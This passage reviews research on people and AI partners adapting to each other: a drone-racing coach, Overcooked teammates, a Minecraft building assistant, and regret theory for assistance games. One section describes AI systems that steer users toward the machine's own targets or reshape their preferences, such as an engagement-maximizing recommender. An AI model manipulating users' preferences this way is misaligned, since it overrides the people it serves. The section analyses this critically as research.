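All these methods assume that a person's policy changes in a regular way. This is a weaker assumption than that the policy is fixed, but it can also be wrong. The table-carrying model treats a person's adaptability as constant throughout the task, and the air hockey program works only if the opponent's changes follow a pattern it can learn.

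### Coaching someone whose skill is growing

A coach expects the learner to change and tries to bring that change about. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built an AI coach for people learning to race drones in a simulator. Their paper, *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, describes coaching as a game in which the learner is rewarded for flying well with the coach's help, while the coach is rewarded for how well the learner would fly if that help stopped.

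The coach shares the controls with the learner. If an expert would turn the drone at 10 degrees a second, the learner's input alone would turn it at 4, and the coach sets its level of assistance to one-half, the drone turns at 7. The coach changes this level from moment to moment, depending on the drone's position and the learner's estimated skill.

The coach trained with simulated learners who followed the Boltzmann model. As a learner gained skill, β rose and their choices became less random. Any success or failure could raise a learner's skill, but success taught novices the most, while failure was more useful to learners who already had some skill. With real people, the coach estimated skill at each gate from how long they took to fly that segment of the course.

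Thirty-three people took part, 11 with each of three kinds of coach. One comparison coach reduced its help on a fixed schedule, and the other stepped in only as much as needed to keep the drone safe and on course. Participants flew two laps alone, trained for about 40 minutes, and then flew two more laps alone.

| Coach | Average cut in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to skill | 27.9% (p = .005) | 3.52 (p < .001) |
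| Fades on a schedule | 11.3% (p = .21) | 2.00 (p = .027) |
| Steps in as little as possible | 6.2% (p = .62) | 1.11 (p = .38) |

The adaptive coach's group improved the most, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p-values from .09 to .16). The researchers count the results as support for their coach, and the direction is consistent, but with 11 people per group, chance could account for the adaptive group's lead. No group practiced without a coach, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from practice alone. The final test came right after training, so it didn't measure how well people retained what they had learned.

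### Steering people who adapt

A machine that can predict how people will adapt to it can choose its behavior to steer theirs. The third machine in the cursor game did this even without a model of the person. Chasnov and colleagues warn that algorithms may need limits when their goals conflict with those of their users. Seeing the outcome may not protect people, because the participants watched their own costs throughout the game and still moved toward the machine's ideal.

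Steering also affects some people more than others. In the table-carrying example, people who readily give way end up doing it the robot's way, while stubborn people get their own. Giving way benefits both the person and the robot if the robot's way is better, but if it is worse, most of the harm falls on the most accommodating people.

A machine might change what people want, in addition to changing what they do, as the machines in these experiments did. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this possibility using reward functions, which specify how much a person values each outcome. In the model, a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. The paper shows that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they may not want, as happened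 with the simulated recommender that maximized long-term engagement.

Even if a machine can model how a person's preferences will change, its designers still have to decide which preferences it should serve. Suppose a fitness app could turn a reluctant beginner into someone who loves marathons. The beginner would see all those early mornings as a waste, while the marathon runner would think the app had done a great service. If the designers count only the later preferences, they would also have to approve of an app that turned its users into people who love using the app. If they count only the earlier ones, the app can never help anyone acquire a new interest. Requiring approval from both the earlier and the later self would rule out many changes that people are glad of afterward. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences can change, and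 find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

Coaching is the best argument for letting machines sometimes steer people. In the model by Wang and colleagues, the coach withholds extra help that the learner would welcome in the moment, so that the learner improves. People who hire a coach are asking for this. The study's participants also gave the adaptive coach better average ratings than the other two coaches for not intervening too much, so a coach that shapes people's learning need not feel controlling.

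This kind of steering is easier to accept for two reasons. The learner has chosen the goal, a faster lap with fewer crashes, and the coach doesn't change it. The coach also gains nothing by making the learner dependent, because its reward is based on how the learner would do alone. Neither was true of the cursor machine, which pursued its own target using a rule that worked only while it was in force.

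Testing people without the machine can show whether they have gained a skill, but not whether a change in their preferences was welcome. A learner can switch the coach off, fly a lap and compare the time with a standard they held before the coaching. Someone whose tastes a machine has changed will keep acting on the new tastes after the machine is gone, and may sincerely approve of them. To judge whether they welcomed the change, a designer would need to know what they wanted beforehand, including how they were willing to be changed.

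## What do Overcooked studies show about people adapting to an AI partner?

Much of the research on AI teammates tests them in a cooking game called Overcooked. Hundreds of papers describe AI partners for the game, but few follow one person through enough games with the same partner to see how that person changes. In one study that did, people gradually took over more of the deliveries while the team's score stayed level, so the scores alone would not have shown the change.

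### The game and its kitchens

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted the commercial video game Overcooked for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, with five kitchens that later studies still use. Two chefs share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it onto a plate, carry it to a serving counter and start again. Both get the same points for each delivery, and they can't talk to each other.

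In Cramped Room, the chefs mainly have to stay out of each other's way. Asymmetric Advantages gives each chef a separate area, so they can work almost independently. In Forced Coordination, one chef can reach the onions and plates and the other can reach the pots, so neither can make soup alone. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop around a counter. Counter Circuit is a longer loop, where passing onions over the counter saves walking around it.

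Two chefs in the ring work well together if they both walk clockwise or both walk counterclockwise, but they block each other if they walk in opposite directions. Each shared direction is a *convention*, one of several ways of coordinating that work only if both partners follow the same one. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found both habits among agents they had trained the same way from different random starting points. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner, some of these agents preferred to go up and others to go right.

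Overcooked is a good test of teamwork because conventions can make a skilled player a bad partner. People also learn the game within minutes, and the 2019 software let them play it with an AI in a web browser. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practicing first.

In the standard game, both chefs know that the goal is to make soup, whereas the Minecraft assistant has to work out which house its partner wants. Overcooked studies are therefore more informative about how a person and a machine settle on a way of working than about how a machine infers what someone values.

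### Training an agent for people it has never met

The easiest way to give an agent a practice partner is to pair it with a copy of itself, which is called *self-play*. In the ring-shaped kitchen, both copies may settle on walking clockwise and never meet a chef coming the other way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues found that self-play agents did very well with their copies and much worse with people. They also trained a program to imitate recorded human players, and agents that practiced with this program worked better with people.

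The imitation was based on only 12 to 19 games per kitchen, from human recordings that Zhang and colleagues took from the 2019 project. It also repeated the habits of the people in those recordings, whatever its new partner did.

Recordings of human play are expensive, so many later methods simulate varied partners. Fictitious Co-Play trains several self-play agents and keeps early versions of each, which play like beginners. Maximum Entropy Population also rewards the partners for behaving differently from one another. The final agent then practices with the whole group.

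*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice partners biases. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar partners and describes how to make them. Each partner has its own hidden reward. A partner might lose 20 points for picking up a plate, gain 10 for picking up an onion, or gain a little for every moment it stands still. A second agent trains alongside each partner and learns the best response to it, such as fetching all the plates for a partner that avoids them. Researchers then choose a varied set of these partners and train one final agent with all of them.

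Some methods search for varied partners by selecting those that score well with copies of themselves and badly with everyone else, on the assumption that they must follow different conventions. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, explain that these partners can instead learn a "handshake", such as turning around twice at the start, and sabotage the game if the other chef doesn't do the same. An agent gains little from practicing with such partners, because few people play like that.

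To avoid this, Chaudhary and colleagues first trained a model that generates only cooperative partners, and then stopped changing it. A second program searches among those partners for ones that the agent handles badly, measured by

regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the agent

A partner that earns 100 points with its copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60, so the agent gets more practice with it. The search does not favor partners that stand in a corner, because they earn nothing with anyone and have a regret of zero. When the researchers had the program search for the lowest-scoring partners instead, it picked ones that stood in corners.

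All these partners react to what happens in the kitchen, but none of them learns anything about the agent. Varied partners prepare an agent for not knowing which person it will meet, but not for a person who changes their behavior in response to the agent.

### First contact

The human studies of these agents are mostly very short. Chaudhary and colleagues had 40 people play one round with each of six agents. In a kitchen that allows both onion and tomato soup, people scored 38 percent more with the new agent than with the best earlier one, but in the Counter Circuit kitchen the scores did not differ significantly. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people complete a tutorial and then play one game of 200 steps with each of six agents. In Wang and colleagues' study, a game of 200 steps took about 40 seconds.

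A study like this measures how easy an agent is to work with on first meeting, which matters for a robot that serves strangers. It gives people little time to discover their partner's habits, let alone change their own. Both teams also randomized the order in which people met the agents. This makes the comparison fair by spreading people's learning evenly across the agents, but researchers studying co-adaptation would want to measure that learning.

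The AI partner may still adapt within one short game. Zhang and colleagues trained their agent with varied partners in many computer-generated kitchens and had it predict what would happen next, which depends partly on what the partner will do. When one pot needs a single onion and a nearer pot needs two, the agent uses the nearer pot if its partner is well trained, relying on the partner to finish it, but walks to the other pot if its partner is poorly trained, so that at least one soup starts cooking. When it played with people, its internal estimate of their skill loosely matched the experience they reported. People scored more with this agent than with the other five and rated it the most likely to adapt to them.

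### Twenty games with the same partner

In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) kept people with one partner for longer. The study demonstrates software they built for running experiments with people and AI agents. In a copy of Cramped Room, 29 people recruited online each played 20 episodes with an agent trained by self-play, whose policy never changed. Another 40 people played in pairs. After exclusions, mainly for inactivity, the analysis covered 23 people who played with the AI and 18 human pairs.

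The human pairs delivered more dishes as they practiced. The scores of people paired with the AI did not change significantly, but the share of dishes delivered by the person rather than the AI grew over the 20 episodes.

Since the agent's policy was fixed, the change must have begun with the people. The agent presumably delivered a smaller share because its partner more often reached the finished soup first. McDonald and Gonzalez think people were still getting better at the game, but that the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid the improvement. They also suggest that people would rather deliver dishes than fill pots. That would make sense if people enjoy seeing the score go up, though the study didn't test this.

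The experiment doesn't show whether people learned their partner's habits or just the game. Someone who had practiced with a different partner might also have delivered more by the twentieth episode. Swapping in an agent with different habits at that point would help tell the two apart, because people who had adapted to the first agent should do worse. People's beliefs about their partner may also have affected the results. Those paired with the AI saw a simulated waiting room, as if another player were about to join, and later answered a questionnaire about whether they thought their partner was human. The comparison with human pairs is also limited, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately rather than assigning people at random.

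Even so, the result shows a risk in training agents on recordings of people. A model based on the first few episodes would predict too few deliveries by the end, and designers couldn't detect the error from a steady team score.

### Why no agent can cooperate with everyone

Learning to cooperate is harder when the partner is also learning. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games* that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner.

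A small example makes this plausible. Suppose two players must choose the same recipe, tomato or lettuce, in every round. One possible partner always chooses tomato if you choose it in the first round, but otherwise always avoids your choice. Another does the same with lettuce. Each would cooperate perfectly with someone who always made the right salad. But you can't tell them apart before your first choice, and if you choose wrong, your partner will never match you. Making that choice at random fails with each of them half the time.

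Few people hold a grudge like that, so the proof doesn't rule out learning to cooperate with people, but it does mean designers have to assume something about how a partner adapts. The designers of the table-carrying robot, for example, assumed that people respond only to the last few moves. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest a *cognitive hierarchy*, in which each player reasons one step further than the partner they expect to meet.

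### Training followers, then a leader

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) turned this hierarchy into a way of training agents. Its kitchen has three recipes: lettuce and onion, potato and broccoli, and tomato and carrot. A divider separates the chefs, and every recipe needs one ingredient from each side. The chefs chop their ingredients and put them on a shared plate, and the chef on the right delivers the dish. They have 40 steps per episode and play five episodes in a row with the same partner. Each recipe is a convention, so chefs who choose different recipes deliver nothing.

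The training has three levels:

1. The level-0 partners are three hand-written programs. Each makes one recipe, whatever the other chef does.
2. Each level-1 agent trains with all three programs. It doesn't know which one it has, so it learns to wait and then follow. In 85.5 percent of episodes, it committed to a recipe after its partner did.
3. The level-2 agent, which is the final product, trains with ten level-1 agents that have finished training. If it waited too, nobody would start, so it learns to lead. With new level-1 partners, it committed first in 79.6 percent of episodes. When it did, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84 percent of the time.

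This is *nested reasoning*. A level-0 chef ignores its partner, a level-1 chef predicts what its partner will do, and a level-2 chef takes into account how its partner will react to it. The waiting and the leading emerged without being programmed, because each was the best way to score with partners from the level below.

Level-1 partners are no longer changed by training, but they still adapt to the other chef because their fixed rule depends on the history of play. NestRL therefore keeps a version of the fixed-human assumption, in which the way the partner adapts is fixed but the agent can influence the partner's behavior.

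Biswas and colleagues tested the level-2 agent with ten new level-1 partners. They also created a harder version with six recipes, in which each partner could make only two and the agent had to find out which. They compared the agent with five earlier designs that had trained only with fixed partners, and with the language model GPT-6.1, which read descriptions of the kitchen and chose actions such as picking up or chopping an ingredient.

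| Agent | Success with partners who can make every recipe | Success with partners who can make only two |
|---|---|---|
| Five earlier designs | 35–56% | 28–41% |
| GPT-6.1 | 89% | 33% |
| NestRL | 82% | 77% |

The earlier designs could cook, succeeding in about 95 percent of episodes with the fixed partners they had trained with. With level-1 partners, they usually waited for the partner to lead, but the partner didn't. GPT-6.1 did well when it could pick any recipe and let its partner follow. When partners had hidden limits, its success rate rose from 16 percent in the first episode of a round to 46 percent in the fifth, so it was slowly learning about them.

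Most of the benefit came from the training rather than the agent's design. When the earlier designs also trained with level-1 partners, their success rates in the three-recipe kitchen rose to between 68 and 92 percent, and three slightly outscored NestRL's design. But the test favors agents trained this way, because the new partners came from the same procedure as the training partners and so had also learned to wait and follow.

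In the six-recipe kitchen, the level-2 agent appears to test what its partner can use by picking up an ingredient. Partners who could use the ingredient typically responded after 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who couldn't. When the first ingredient was wrong, the agent changed course in 61 percent of episodes, but only 21 percent of those changes led to a dish, so it recovered from about one wrong start in eight. It succeeded mainly because 87 percent of its first choices suited the partner. We would expect that rate from an agent that guesses which of the three kinds of partner it has in the first episode of a round and remembers the answer for the other four.

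### What the theorem guarantees

Agents that learn together can develop private habits that have nothing to do with cooking. Biswas and colleagues call a pair of policies a *signaling convention* if it relies on an arbitrary habit of this kind and neither policy fits any other successful pair. They prove that nested training never produces one, under three assumptions:

1. The level-0 programs contain no signaling conventions.
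2. At every level, the agent learns the policy with the highest average score against at least two partners from the level below, each equally likely. Some single policy must also be a best response to every one of those partners.
3. The partners' policies stay frozen while the agent trains.

The proof starts with the agent's average score against its k partners:

(V_1 + V_2 + … + V_k)/k ≤ (V_1* + V_2* + … + V_k*)/k

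V_j is the agent's score with partner j, and V_j* is the best score anyone could get with that partner. The two sides are equal only if the agent does as well as possible with every partner. By the second assumption, some policy achieves this, so the policy with the highest average score must achieve it too. The agent therefore does as well as possible with every partner. A policy from a signaling convention does so only with a partner who shares the signal, and the level-0 programs have no signals, so a level-1 agent can't have such a policy. The same argument applies to level 2 and beyond.

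The second assumption is hard to meet because an agent that has to find out which recipe its partner is making must score as well as one that knew from the start, which is possible only if finding out doesn't lower its score. The trained agents also fell short of perfect scores, so they didn't fully meet this assumption. The theorem rules out secret signals as a cause of failure, but a partner that doesn't use them may still be hard to work with.

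The experiments support the theorem's main point. Agents that had trained together succeeded every time with their own partners but only 18.75 percent of the time with agents from other training runs. These mismatched pairs often failed even when both agents had settled on the same recipe. Agents with nested training saw their success rate fall by only 5 to 28 percentage points with new partners.

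### Ten episodes with each agent

Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE. PACE was the strongest of the earlier designs and had trained only with fixed partners. The teams delivered a dish in 79.6 percent of episodes with NestRL and 52 percent with PACE (p = .024). People felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive (4.42 versus 2.56 on a seven-point scale).

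Success also rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, and the difference between these trends was significant (p = .008). The researchers attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person. But people were learning too, and someone who discovers that their partner tends to lead can follow. Erasing the agent's memory after every episode would separate the two explanations, because any rise that remained would be due to the people.

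The practice rounds may have helped NestRL. Before the test, everyone played eleven episodes with rule-based partners, and the instructions warned that an AI partner might prefer different recipes. If those practice partners each stuck to one recipe, as the level-0 programs do, people had the same training as a level-1 agent and may also have learned to wait and follow. NestRL had trained to lead partners who do this. People who expect to lead would be a harder test, although NestRL can also follow, at least in simulations, where it succeeded about as often when its partner committed first.

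PACE may also have been a weak baseline, because in simulations it did as well as NestRL once it had nested training. The human study is therefore evidence for training agents with partners who adapt, but it doesn't show that one design is better than another.

### A new partner or a responsive one

CooT, the agent built by Wang and colleagues, adapts to a new partner without further training. It is a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. It learned from recorded games in which agents played the best response to 36 varied and biased partners. With a new partner, it takes the last five games as input and predicts what an agent playing the best response to that partner would do next.

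The researchers tested how CooT adapts when its partner changes without warning. In Coordination Ring, it played a few games with one simulated partner and then played with another. One partner avoided standing still, one favored it, and one avoided plates. Over the six possible switches, CooT took an average of 3.67 games to score as well with the new partner as it would have without a switch. Three of the switches took five or six games, which is about how long it takes for the old partner's games to drop out of CooT's five-game memory.

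A sudden switch to a new partner is easier to handle than a partner who adapts to the agent. The new partner has a settled way of playing, and CooT's actions didn't cause the switch and don't change the partner's preferences, so the evidence CooT gathers stays valid. When a partner is also learning, the agent's actions while gathering evidence change the behavior it is trying to learn.

Consider again two chefs who must choose the same one of two recipes. One begins with tomato and the other with lettuce. If both switch to whatever the other made last time, they trade places and fail again, and this continues forever. If each switches with probability p, they match in the next round only when exactly one of them switches:

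P(match) = 2p(1 − p)

The probability is zero at p = 1, 18 percent at 0.9, and peaks at 50 percent at 0.5. A chef who always switches would recover from a mismatch with a new, settled partner in a single round, but would never coordinate with a copy of itself. If one chef stays put and the other always switches, they match in the next round. NestRL's agent learned to commit early for much the same reason.

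Because people respond to their partner, the human study of CooT is a broader test than the partner switches. Wang and colleagues had 36 people play eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. Average scores were 63.5 with CooT, 53.0 with an agent trained by Maximum Entropy Population, 51.0 with one that copied best responses, and 40.5 with one trained by the method of Yu and colleagues. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner.

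With simulated partners in the same kitchen, the agent trained with Yu and colleagues' method had the highest average score of these four, 41.1, compared with 38.3 for CooT. It may have helped that those partners had hidden rewards like the ones this agent had trained with. The agent's last-place result with human partners is a reason to doubt rankings based only on simulated ones.

The participants' comments are also a reason to be careful with ratings of how adaptive an agent is. The Maximum Entropy agent doesn't learn from one game to the next, but several people thought it did. One wrote that it "seems to learn how to use the central block", and another that it improved a lot by the end. Others thought it had become worse. Some of this may have been luck, but only the participants could learn between games, so part of the change they saw in the agent probably came from changes in how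 they played.

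## Does assistance fail when it treats the person's policy as fixed?

Most of the Overcooked agents were trained with partners whose policies stayed fixed, as are most assistants that infer a person's goal. This often does little harm. One assistant trained this way helped people build houses in Minecraft, and theory suggests that an assistant can also help people who change their behavior, as long as they rarely do so. But if people with one goal start to act like people with another, the assistant can become confident in the wrong goal, and more data will make it more confident.

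### Turning a game for two into a problem for one

*Human-AI Collaboration*, an online post about this research, calls assistance games "extremely intractable to solve" and explains that researchers usually simplify them to a single agent. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the human policy is fixed, finding the assistant's best response is the same as solving a planning problem for a single agent. Laidlaw and colleagues rely on this result.

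To see why, put the person's goal into the part of the world that the assistant can't see. The human policy gives the probability of each human act in every state and for every goal, so the planner can average over what the person might do:

P(next state | state, assistant's act, goal) = the sum over human acts of π(human act | state, goal) × T(next state | state, both acts)

Here π is the human policy and T, as before, gives the probability of each next state. The person's choice is now part of how the world responds to the assistant. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters.

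An assistant that treats the person's policy as fixed may still wait to see where the person puts the next block, because knowing the goal helps it. It can also affect what the person does by changing the house. But its plans don't account for the person starting to follow a different rule because of how the assistant behaves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues criticize earlier work for treating the person as part of the environment. They argue that a model has to treat the person as a decision-maker to explain why people teach.

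Their own paper also reduces the game to a problem for one planner, but in a different way. An imaginary coordinator chooses a policy for the robot and another for the human to follow. They concede that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality". Whether the person's policy is fixed in advance or assigned by a coordinator, the reduction doesn't describe someone who works out what to do while using the assistant.

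### Fans who stop clicking

Suppose half of a video app's users are true-crime fans, and the app is designed to identify them. Fans click on 80 percent of the true-crime videos they see, and everyone else clicks on 20 percent. Then the fans notice that each click brings more true-crime videos, so they hide their interest by clicking on only 40 percent, while the app still uses the old rates to infer who is a fan.

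A user now scrolls past five true-crime videos in a row. The probability that this user is a fan is

Old model: 0.2⁵ / (0.2⁵ + 0.8⁵) = 0.001

Correct model: 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.8⁵) = 0.19

The old model gives a 0.1 percent chance, when the correct figure is 19 percent. Whether the error matters depends on what the app does next. If a true-crime video is worth ten units to a fan and costs anyone else one unit of annoyance, the app should show it whenever the probability of a fan is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. With the correct estimate it would carry on, but with the old one it stops. It then collects no more clicks that could correct the mistake, so the false estimate is performatively stable. (A fan who was hiding to get fewer of these videos will be pleased.)

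Even a hiding fan would skip five videos in a row only about 8 percent of the time. The next table shows what happens over 20 videos when a fan clicks at exactly the average rate for fans.

| Share of videos that fans now click on | Old model's probability of a fan | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 98.9% |
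| 40% | 0.4% | 89% |

The old model multiplies the odds by four for every click and divides them by four for every skip. A fan who clicks 60 percent of the time still clicks more often than they skip, so the app gets the right answer, though it needs three times as many videos to become equally sure. Below 50 percent, skips outnumber clicks and the app moves toward the wrong answer. After 50 videos with a 40 percent click rate, the old model puts the chance that the person is a fan at about one in a million, while the correct model puts it at 99.5 percent.

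In general, an observer with a lot of data and a wrong model settles on the goal under which its model best predicts what the person does. How much people's behavior has changed therefore matters less than whether it now looks more like that of someone with a different goal.

### A building assistant for real players

The best evidence for treating the person's policy as fixed comes from Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues gave the human player a house blueprint that the assistant couldn't see. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct block earned both players a point, and each wrong one lost them a point.

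PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed even with a fixed human model. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. Its neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search uses those predictions to compare possible moves. With a human model that imitated recorded players, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 27 percent of the house, compared with about 7 percent for the best version of PPO.

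Sixteen people then tried the AssistanceZero assistant. Each built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained mainly by imitation, and with an expert human helper. They didn't know which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Players particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high, a player could break one block and it would remove the other extra blocks.

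So an assistant trained with a fixed human model can be useful to real people, whose behavior changes. The study can't show that the assumption did no harm, because none of the assistants had trained with a human model that learned to adjust to them. The gap between 3.1 and 4.0 could come partly from the assumption or entirely from the expert's greater skill. The conditions were also favorable, because players wanted the assistant to know their goal and each built only one house with it, which left little time to develop new habits or lose old ones.

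### What the best human player would respond to

Laidlaw and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that the human's actions depend only on the state and the goal. They cite the original work on assistance games, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on these two things. But in the optimal pair of human and robot policies described in that work, the human's actions also depend on the robot's belief about the goal.

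A small example shows why the robot's belief matters. Suppose a person wants one of four dishes and has two turns before the robot cooks. On each turn, she can ring a bell or stay silent. If she can take account of what the robot already believes, her first turn narrows the four dishes to two and her second leaves one, so the robot always cooks the right dish.

If her action depends instead only on the dish she wants and the state of the kitchen, which looks the same on both turns, she has to follow the same rule each time. The best she can do is always ring for one dish, never ring for another, and toss a coin on each turn to decide whether to ring for a third. The robot identifies the first two dishes every time and the third half the time, and it never cooks the fourth. Averaged over the four dishes, it is right 62.5 percent of the time.

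This simplification does less harm in Minecraft than in the kitchen, because blocks stay where the player puts them, so the unfinished house records most of what the player has already done. The researchers also relaxed it in practice. They gave their imitation-based human models a memory of earlier play because it improved predictions of what people would do. Those models were still fixed while the assistant trained, but they could respond to what the assistant had done earlier in the game. The success of AssistanceZero is therefore evidence for using a fixed model of the person, but much weaker evidence that the person's acts depend only on the state and the goal.

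### Learning from solo and assisted players

If people play differently with an assistant, a human model trained on solo play should predict assisted play badly. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with recordings of both kinds of play. Five people built houses in 18 episodes, half of which they played alone and half with an experienced human player as the assistant. The researchers trained one imitation model on the solo episodes, one on the assisted episodes and one on all 18, then measured how well each predicted actions that weren't in its training data. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

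| Training data | Error on solo play | Error on assisted play |
|---|---|---|
| Nine solo episodes | 2.11 | 2.15 |
| Nine assisted episodes | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| All 18 episodes | 1.89 | 1.99 |

Each model best predicts the kind of play it was trained on, as we would expect if assistance changes what people do, but the differences are small. On assisted play, the gap in cross entropy is 0.09. If the measure uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model trained on assisted play gave the players' actual moves about 9 percent more probability on average than the other model did.

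The amount of data mattered more than whether it came from solo or assisted play. Adding nine assisted episodes to the solo ones cut the error on solo play by 0.22, so the model learned a good deal about how people play alone from recordings of assisted players. This is mild evidence for the fixed-human assumption.

The comparison can't support much more than this. It covers only five people and nine episodes of each kind, so one unusual player could produce a gap of 0.09, and the paper gives no margin of error for these figures. The gap could also appear without any change in the players' policies, because a helper changes the task. The helper was a skilled human, so the recordings don't show how people behave around the AI assistant the researchers later trained.

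The researchers also found that the model that best predicts people doesn't necessarily produce the best assistant. Pure imitation models had the lowest prediction errors, but their small mistakes accumulated and they built houses more slowly than people do. Models that added planning to imitation predicted individual moves slightly worse, but they built at close to human speed and generally produced more helpful assistants. The least helpful assistants were trained with models that assumed people play almost optimally. Those models were also fixed, but their main fault was that people don't play that way. When an assistant trained with a fixed human model performs poorly, the cause may therefore be that the model was inaccurate from the start, not that it was fixed.

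### Regret when both sides learn

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let both players' policies change. In each round of their assistance game, the person may have a new preference. The person acts first, the assistant responds, and the reward they share is between 0 and 1. To judge how well the two learn to work together, the researchers define *assistance regret*:

assistance regret = α × (the most that any fixed pair of policies could have earned) − (what the two actually earned)

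The best fixed pair is chosen in hindsight, with every preference that came up already known. The target is that pair's score multiplied by α, a number between 0 and 1, and regret is the target minus what the players earned. Suppose the best fixed pair would have earned 800 points over 1,000 rounds and the real players earned 600. With α at 1, the regret is 200. With α at 0.632, the target is about 506, which the players beat. Learning succeeds if the regret per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows.

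The paper gives learning methods for both players that succeed with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most researchers believe have none.

The hard part is choosing a good set of responses. Suppose the person can send only two signals, so the assistant needs one dish for each. The person is in one of six equally likely moods. Dish A suits moods 1, 2, 3 and 4, dish B suits 1, 2 and 5, and dish C suits 3, 4 and 6. B and C together suit all six moods. But starting with the single best dish means choosing A, and adding either B or C then covers only one more mood, for a total of five.

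With a few dishes the assistant can try every combination, but with more dishes there are soon too many to try. Picking the most useful dish each time is quick, and each pick closes at least 1/k of the gap to the best possible menu, where k is the number of signals. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total, which never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent. The paper's method is more elaborate but has the same guarantee. This limit would apply even if one planner controlled both players, so it doesn't depend on whether the person's policy stays fixed. It is also a worst case, and an assistant may do much better in ordinary games.

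### A steady person and a quick assistant

The paper's account of how two learners can coordinate bears more directly on the assumption that the person's policy is fixed. The person plans for both players, follows their own part of the plan, and rarely revises it. The assistant never sees the plan. For each action the person might take, it keeps a separate record of which responses have worked well, and it uses a learning method designed to adapt quickly when the best response changes.

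The proof splits the regret in two:

regret = (target − what the planned pair would have earned) + (what the planned pair would have earned − what the players actually earned)

The part before the plus sign depends only on the quality of the plan. The rest is the loss from the assistant not knowing its role. While the plan stays the same, the assistant faces a fixed human policy and can learn its role in the ordinary way, so this loss depends mainly on how often the plan changes. Suppose the assistant makes ten mistakes after every change. Five changes in 1,000 rounds would then lead to 50 mistakes, but a change every ten rounds would leave the assistant wrong in every round.

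The theory therefore doesn't require the person's policy to be fixed. The person can keep changing it, as long as the changes become rare compared with the number of rounds. Similarly, in the cursor game, the person led when the machine was fast. Who led mattered in that game because the person and the machine had different goals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that when both receive the same reward, either player would, as leader, choose the equilibrium that is best for the team.

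Progress can be slow with general learning methods. Their guaranteed bound on regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the bound on average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code the person can use to announce a new plan, the bound grows roughly as √T, and the same halving takes about four times as many rounds. People could therefore help an assistant a great deal by telling it when they are about to change what they do.

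These results are about algorithms, and no people took part. The algorithm the human follows requires more calculation than anyone would do for an everyday choice such as what to have for dinner. The assistant also observes the true reward after every round, whereas a real assistant gets at most a thumbs-up, which people may give or withhold for strategic reasons.

### When preferences react to past play

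The guarantees hold only if the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game starts. An appendix to the paper shows what can go wrong otherwise, using the example of an opponent who has watched all the earlier rounds and picks the person's next preference to do the most damage.

Suppose a person can only nod or wave to tell an assistant whether they want tea, coffee or juice, and an opponent chooses which drink they want in each round. The assistant earns a point by serving the right drink. Whatever the opponent chooses, one of the drinks will be wanted in at most a third of the rounds, so a fixed code for the other two would earn a point in at least two-thirds of them. But the person and the assistant have to choose their policies without knowing each other's latest choice. If the assistant usually takes a nod to mean tea and a wave to mean coffee, for example, neither signal will usually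 get the person juice. The opponent can always find some drink that the two will get right at most half the time. Over many rounds, they therefore fall short of the best fixed code by at least a sixth of a point per round, however they learn.

In general, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that for any number of human acts M from two upward, provided that there are more preferences than acts, some game exists in which the regret is at least

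T × (M − 1) / (2M + 2)

The regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average regret per round never shrinks. This result measures regret against the full best total (α = 1). By the same reasoning, the players miss even the 63 percent target when there are five preferences and four signals, because they earn at most half a point per round on average and the target is at least 0.632 × 4/5, or about 0.506.

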